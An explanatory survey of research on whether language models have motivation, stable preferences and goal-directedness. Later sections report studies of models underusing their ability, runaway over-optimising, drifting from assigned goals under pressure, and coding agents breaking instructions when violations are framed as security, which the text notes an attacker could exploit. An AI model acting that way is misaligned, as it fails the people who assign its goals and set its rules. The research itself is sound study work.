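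Texts written for an outcome the model ranked highly won 51.2 per cent of comparisons against texts written for a low-ranked one, which is no better than chance. But when the researchers added a plain appeal to work hard, the texts won 76.8 per cent of comparisons against texts written without it. The appeal also made the reports on technical failures 66 words longer on average, so the difference was not just a matter of the judges' taste. The models could do better work when told to, which weakens the idea that effort can only fall. The result also suggests that a message can change effort by acting as an instruction, whether or not the model prefers the outcome on offer.

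*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in five unnamed models. Correct answers on a reading test supposedly earned donations for various organisations. In the model with the clearest effect, accuracy rose from 88.9 per cent for the least preferred organisations to 89.5 per cent for the most preferred. On longer tasks that required tools, the researchers found no effect in any model, though they had too little data to detect a small one.

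Both studies tested whether a model works harder for an outside reward. Preferring one kind of work to another is different, and is closer to what the ratings in the main study measure. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested for such a preference in 20 models, including GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On each trial, a model chose between two versions of the same task, one with twice as many items as the other, and then had to do the one it chose. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors.

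When tasks required the same length of output, models generally chose the shorter version more often if the task was tedious. The difference tended to be larger in more capable models. These choices are better evidence than ratings are that models avoid some kinds of work, because the models have to do the version they choose and all the tasks are possible.

Difficulty remains a rival explanation, however. If a model has a 99 per cent chance of sorting or converting each item correctly, it has a 45 per cent chance of getting all 80 items on a list right, but only a 20 per cent chance with 160. A metaphor has no single correct answer, so lengthening a list of metaphors adds less risk of error. A model that avoids errors would therefore appear to avoid tedium. An experiment could separate the two explanations by using dull tasks that are almost impossible to get wrong, such as copying the same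 word many times.

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) measured persistence without a judge. They told models to send a small amount of Bitcoin to various recipients, but the payment tool always returned an error. They counted how many times each model tried before giving up. Separately, they asked the model how much it would like a donation to each recipient, on a scale from 0 to 100. The correlation between the rating and the number of attempts was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

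Of these tests, this one is closest to persistence in people, because every attempt fails and the model decides when to stop. But it is exploratory, and with only about 15 recipients per model, a correlation of 0.50 is compatible with a true value from roughly zero to 0.8. The models may also have been more cautious about paying controversial recipients. Betley and colleagues excluded outright refusals, but caution short of refusal could still have led a model to give up sooner.

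### Behaviour and experience

The usual definition of motivation concerns behaviour and does not mention feelings, so researchers can ask whether a language model has motivation in this sense without asking whether it enjoys a task or finds it boring. Neither Nahum and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues take a position on inner experience.

Evidence from inside a model can strengthen claims based on its behaviour. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found a pattern of internal activity in two models that predicted which tasks the models would choose. The pattern predicted choices better than a comparison program that saw only the text of the tasks, so it seems to contain more than a description of each task. In one of the models, Gemma-3-27B, strengthening the pattern for one task and weakening it for the other made the model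 choose the first task about 99 per cent of the time. Reversing these changes reduced that figure to about 1 per cent.

The pattern also depended on the character the model was playing. It favoured harmless tasks over harmful ones when the model played its ordinary helpful character, but the preference reversed when the researchers told the model to play an evil one. A motivation rating may therefore describe the character a model is playing at the time more than any lasting trait of the model.

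In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for internal patterns that represent emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic, which makes the model, reports that these patterns predicted the model's preferences among 64 activities, and that strengthening a pattern while the model read about an activity changed its preference for that activity. Patterns for pleasant emotions correlated with stronger preferences.

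Such a pattern can help cause a choice without anyone feeling the emotion. The simulated robot that searched for red and blue food also acted on an internal number for each nutrient, and few people would conclude that it felt hungry. Self-reports don't settle whether a model has feelings either, because models learn to produce them from text by people who do. When Nahum and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash that its tasks were meaningless, the average motivation it reported after doing them fell from 83 to 8. A bored person might give the same answer, but a program might also give it just because it had read the word "meaningless".

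## Whether language models hold stable preferences and goals

Whether or not a language model feels anything, its choices can help people predict what it will do if those choices follow a lasting pattern. Suppose Ruth asks a model which of two songs she should learn, and it picks a ballad over a blues song. Later it picks the blues song over a waltz. She can expect it to pick the ballad over the waltz if it has a lasting ranking of songs, but not if it makes up each answer afresh.

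### Fitting one ranking to many choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for preference rankings in 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of events, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth, and asked each model which of two events it would prefer. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options because the answers sometimes varied.

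To allow for this variation, they used a *random-utility model*, in which the value of an outcome fluctuates from one choice to the next. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures the size of the fluctuations. On each choice, both outcomes get a value drawn at random from their own bell curves, and the higher value wins. The chance of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

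where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the ballad's average is one unit above the blues song's and both standard deviations are 1, the chance of choosing the ballad is Φ(1/√2) = Φ(0.71), or 76 per cent. If the waltz is one unit below the blues song and fluctuates as much, the ballad beats the waltz 92 per cent of the time.

Some inconsistency is therefore compatible with having a ranking. With these three songs, the answers would form a circle (ballad over blues, blues over waltz, waltz over ballad, or the reverse) about 10 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent if they were decided by coin tosses. In the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, circles occurred less than 1 per cent of the time, so these models had a ranking and rarely departed from it.

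Smaller models were less consistent, and the formula predicted their choices less accurately. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models gave the answer they ranked highest more than 60 per cent of the time, which is well above chance but leaves many answers that the ranking did not predict.

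Newer models give similar results when the choices concern a single topic. Zhou and Ackerman found that a ranking fitted to each of seven models predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of its held-out choices, although the models did not work harder for outcomes they preferred. In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), eight models chose between films, and between 3.8 and 12.7 per cent of sets of three choices were circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A).

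Models' moral choices are less consistent. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes a test of five models on 12 sets of dilemmas each, with varying severity and order of presentation. A single ranking of moral principles fitted 36 of the 60 sets of choices. GPT-5.2's choices fitted a ranking most often, in 10 of its 12 sets.

### Changing the order, the wording and the job

When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome had that label, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues think this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. As evidence, they show that rankings predict held-out choices better when a model's answers are averaged over both orders of the outcomes, so that choosing the same letter each time counts as a tie. But averaging would also help if the models simply had a bias towards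 one letter, so the improvement does not show that they were indifferent.

The order of the options can severely bias a model's answers. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports tests of 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term options. In some cases, a model gave the same answer in both orders on fewer than 10 per cent of pairs of questions. In those cases, results from only one order would mostly reflect the order rather than the model's preferences.

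Small changes of wording matter less. In the film study, the large models' rankings correlated at 0.84 to 0.88 across similar questions about preference. Their rankings of films to recommend to a general audience correlated with the other rankings at only about 0.3. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, since people also recommend films that are not their own favourites, but it makes a ranking of what a model "prefers" a poor guide to what it will recommend.

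Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether a model's judgements change with the task it is doing. They asked five models to compare 15 countries on questions such as which has "better vibes" or a higher life expectancy. The models answered either with no further context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The researchers compared every pair of these settings for each model and question, and found a significant change in 37 per cent of the comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed most often, in 33 of its 60 comparisons, and the small Llama 3.1 8B least often, in 15.

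Mazeika and colleagues had found that the rankings they measured barely changed when they put long software logs before the question. The two results are compatible, because the logs were irrelevant to the choice, whereas a news article and a video blog suit different answers. A model writing a video blog also has to speak as its presenter. Its choices may therefore show what it expects such a person to say, and its own ranking, if it has one, could stay the same.

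Trhlik and colleagues also compared 50 outcomes of the kind used in *Utility Engineering*. The broad order of categories stayed the same across settings, but the *exchange rates* did not. An exchange rate is the amount of one good that a model treats as equal to a given amount of another. Mazeika and colleagues had calculated such rates by fitting the utility of N units of a good with the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b

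Suppose the utility of saving N lives in a country is a ln N + b, where a is 1 for two countries and b is 2.3 higher for one of them. One life there then has the same utility as e^2.3, or about 10, lives in the other country. Mazeika and colleagues reported an exchange rate of roughly this size for GPT-4o between Japanese and American lives. If the difference in b falls by 0.9, the exchange rate drops to about four to one. Most utilities in their study lay between −3 and 3, so a moderate change in utility can change an exchange rate a lot.

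In the study by Trhlik and colleagues, the median exchange rate changed by a factor of 2.47 between settings. It is therefore unsafe to predict a model's decisions from a single figure for how it trades off lives. A developer who plans to use a model to write news articles should measure its preferences while it writes them.

### Several rankings in one model

Inconsistent choices might also come from a model that has more than one ranking. Suppose a model uses each of these rankings of Ruth's songs a third of the time:

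| Ranking | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ballad | Blues | Waltz |
| B | Blues | Waltz | Ballad |
| C | Waltz | Ballad | Blues |

The ballad beats the blues song in rankings A and C, the blues song beats the waltz in A and B, and the waltz beats the ballad in B and C. Each ranking is consistent, but the model's usual answers form a cycle. Voters can produce the same result in an election, known as Condorcet's paradox.

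Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found circular preferences in seven open-weight models (which anyone can download). One task used dilemmas in which a runaway car must hit one of two people. GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. Inconsistencies remained when they compared only questions with the same wording and order.

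Their statistical test assumes that choices about every item are equally noisy. The formula in *Utility Engineering* lets the noise differ between items, so it could account for some of the violations they counted, but not for a circle like the one above. Under the formula, the outcome with the higher average is always chosen more than half the time.

A mixture of several rankings often predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking. On the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The highest figures are less reliable because, in tests on simulated data, the method recovered up to four rankings well but was less accurate with five.

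Chawla and colleagues suggest that each ranking may represent a different system of values, picked up from the many people who wrote or rated the training text. Their factual tasks make this harder to believe. It took about 4.5 rankings to explain Qwen 2.5 14B's answers about which of two isotopes has the longer half-life, a question that doesn't involve values. The extra rankings may be rules of thumb that a model uses when it hasn't learned the answer.

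Whatever the rankings represent, they affect the answers users get. A user sees one answer, which may come from a ranking that differs from the average. Training that improves a model's average preferences could therefore still leave some users with answers it was meant to remove.

### Does a model use the ability it has?

A ranking shows which outcome a model would choose, but not how well it will pursue a goal. If Ruth asks a model to plan her practice and the plan is poor, the model may be unable to make a better one or may not have used the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these explanations. They define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its abilities towards a given goal:

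goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

A score of 1 means that the model did as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means that it did no better than it would by acting at random. The difficult part is estimating how well the model would do if it fully used its abilities. Everitt and colleagues estimated this by testing the separate skills that a task needs.

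In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error of about 10 per cent. If two blocks are 9 and 8 centimetres tall, comparing one reading of each identifies the taller block about 80 per cent of the time. Averaging nine readings of each raises this to more than 99 per cent.

The researchers first gave each model the sole task of estimating one block's height, and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers built by someone who makes errors of that size and picks the two blocks that seem tallest. The average height of these towers is the predicted result with full use of ability. Block heights ranged from 5 to 10 centimetres, so two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. With invented figures for two models, the measure works like this:

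| | Random result | Full use of ability | Actual result | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful measurer | 15 cm | 17 cm | 16.5 cm | 0.75 |
| Poor measurer | 15 cm | 16.5 cm | 16.5 cm | 1 |

Both models build equally tall towers, but only the poor measurer does its best.

In another task, the models knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. A third task also required them to build the towers, while the program changed 20 per cent of their actions at random and sometimes interrupted them with text from Wikipedia. The last task combined everything, including the measuring. Each task used three, four or five blocks.

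Everitt and colleagues tested eight models for goal-directedness. The newest were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the scores are now dated. Those two scored highest, but most of the eight fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each one only once and built a poor pair of towers.

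Long conversations can make a model's work worse, but this did not explain most of the shortfall. The Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the steps one at a time in a single conversation than when they had to manage the whole task themselves. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something more general than skill at one of them.

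Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it performed much worse than its measuring ability allowed. Direct appeals to work hard also had a clear effect on writing by the newer models that Zhou and Ackerman tested, so models of both generations had some unused ability.

A model can score low for reasons other than a general lack of motivation. Developers may have trained it to keep answers short, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. The task may also conflict with the model's values. Zhou and Ackerman found that texts written for a harmful cause won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons against texts written for no cause. The formula would count this as low goal-directedness, although many people would want a model to hold back in such cases.

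The measure also covers only goals that someone assigns. As *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out, a model with a different aim may do its assigned work well because that serves its own aim. A high score therefore helps predict how well an agent will do a job, but doesn't show that the agent shares its user's goals. If the score is low, a test of the whole job may underestimate what the model could do.

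### Keeping two levels steady

The tower tasks end once the model has finished its towers, but in *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2026) tested whether models can keep to a goal for 100 steps when doing too much is as bad as doing too little. In the simplest task, a model had to keep one internal level near a target of 100. At each step, the level moved up or down at random by a few units, and the model chose how much to eat to raise it. In a harder version, the model had to manage two independent levels.

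The model earned one point for each unit it ate. When a level was more than ten units from its target, the model lost ten points for every unit of the gap. Unlike the homeostatic reward described earlier, which is the fall in drive, this scheme rewards eating even above the target, though the penalty soon outweighs the points earned.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose ran each task ten times with Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024. Both mostly succeeded with one level. With two, both models sometimes drove one level far past its target. Pihlakas and Kuriakose give examples instead of a failure rate. Some runs went well to the end, and in many others the model behaved sensibly for tens of steps first. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept the first level near its target but did this with the second:

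| Step | Units eaten | Distance above target |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 31 | 15 | 309 |
| 32 | 20 | 327 |
| 33 | 25 | 354 |
| 34 | 30 | 381 |
| 99 | 325 | 10,984 |

At step 99, the model gained 325 points for eating and lost about 110,000 for exceeding the target. In two other runs, the slide began at steps 42 and 67.

In another task, which had no target, the model divided up to ten units a step between two stores, and each extra unit was worth less the fuller the store was. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku shared the units fairly evenly at first, but from step 11 it put all ten into the first store. By the end, the first store held 1,076 units and the second held 154. Ten more units would have earned 0.9 points in the first store and 6.3 in the second, before a further penalty for imbalance. Telling the models that balance was beneficial helped, but did not prevent all the failures.

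### Maximising or counting?

Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to a *runaway optimiser*, an agent that keeps increasing one quantity at the expense of everything else. One explanation they consider is that models fall back on maximising when they are unsure. Training might encourage this if it adds up separate rewards, since an agent can then get a high total by pursuing one and neglecting the others. Another explanation is that models copy the pattern of their earlier answers, which remain in the conversation.

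The printed runs fit copying better, because in both tasks GPT-4o mini appears to continue a sequence of numbers. There was no limit on eating, so an agent that wanted to eat as much as possible could have eaten thousands of units at the first step. GPT-4o mini instead ate 15, 20, 25, 30 and then 35 units. In the task with two stores, it gave the first store 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and then 0 units, and stayed at 0.

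GPT-4o mini also made the opposite error, harvesting too little. In a potato-harvesting task, it repeated a cycle of 2, 3 and 4 units while the supply was at its maximum of 20. Under the simulation's rules, it could have taken 5 at every step without reducing the supply, so it harvested less than a maximiser would have.

Other explanations are possible, including a gradual change in the model's internal activity over a long, repetitive task. An experiment could remove the model's previous answers and show it only the current levels, which are all it needs. If the slide stopped, copying would be the likely cause. Changing how training combines rewards might correct a tendency to maximise, but clearing the history would be an easier remedy for copying. In either case, an agent that goes wrong at step 42 could pass a 30-step test.

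### Leaving an assigned goal

*BioBlue* tested models without trying to divert them from their goals. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) studied *goal drift*, an agent's tendency to move away from an assigned goal over time. It did so partly by putting agents under pressure. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund with instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received news and emails that favoured the other goal but did not order it to change.

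The researchers measured drift as the share of the budget an agent put into suitable stocks without pressure, minus the share it put into them under pressure. An agent that invests 80 per cent of its budget in low-emission companies without pressure and 60 per cent under pressure has a drift of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

All four models drifted. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the models were simply told to maximise profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when they were simply told to minimise emissions. Drift fell sharply when they were also told that this was their only goal.

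Stronger instructions were not enough when the agent had to seek profits for a while, as a means of cutting emissions later, and then switch to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of seeking profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 rounds, though it sometimes kept a few that it should have sold. An agent that fails to switch drifts from its main goal by persisting with a temporary one, which resembles the human persistence bias.

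To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking rounds with one token repeated to the same length. Most drift scores fell considerably, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. When they instead filled the agent's past replies with meaningless text, drift grew with the number of such replies. This suggests that agents copy what they appear to have done before, as in *BioBlue*, but most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

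More recent agents resist pressure better than earlier ones, but they can still copy another agent's mistakes. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that these agents kept to their goal under pressure in a similar trading simulation. When they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted from the goal, however, they often continued the drift. A company that hands a half-finished job from a cheap model to a better one could therefore pass on the cheap model's mistakes. Giving the new agent only the original instructions and the current state of the work, rather than the full record, might prevent this.

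Models can also drift towards values they learned in training. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 on programming work with instructions that set one value against another, such as convenience against security. The agents broke their instructions more often when the pressure to do so appealed to a safety-related value. They also tended to break them more as the work went on, although this effect was less consistent. An attacker who knows this can make an agent break a rule by presenting the violation as a security measure, even though an agent that breaks rules to protect users' security may seem well aligned.
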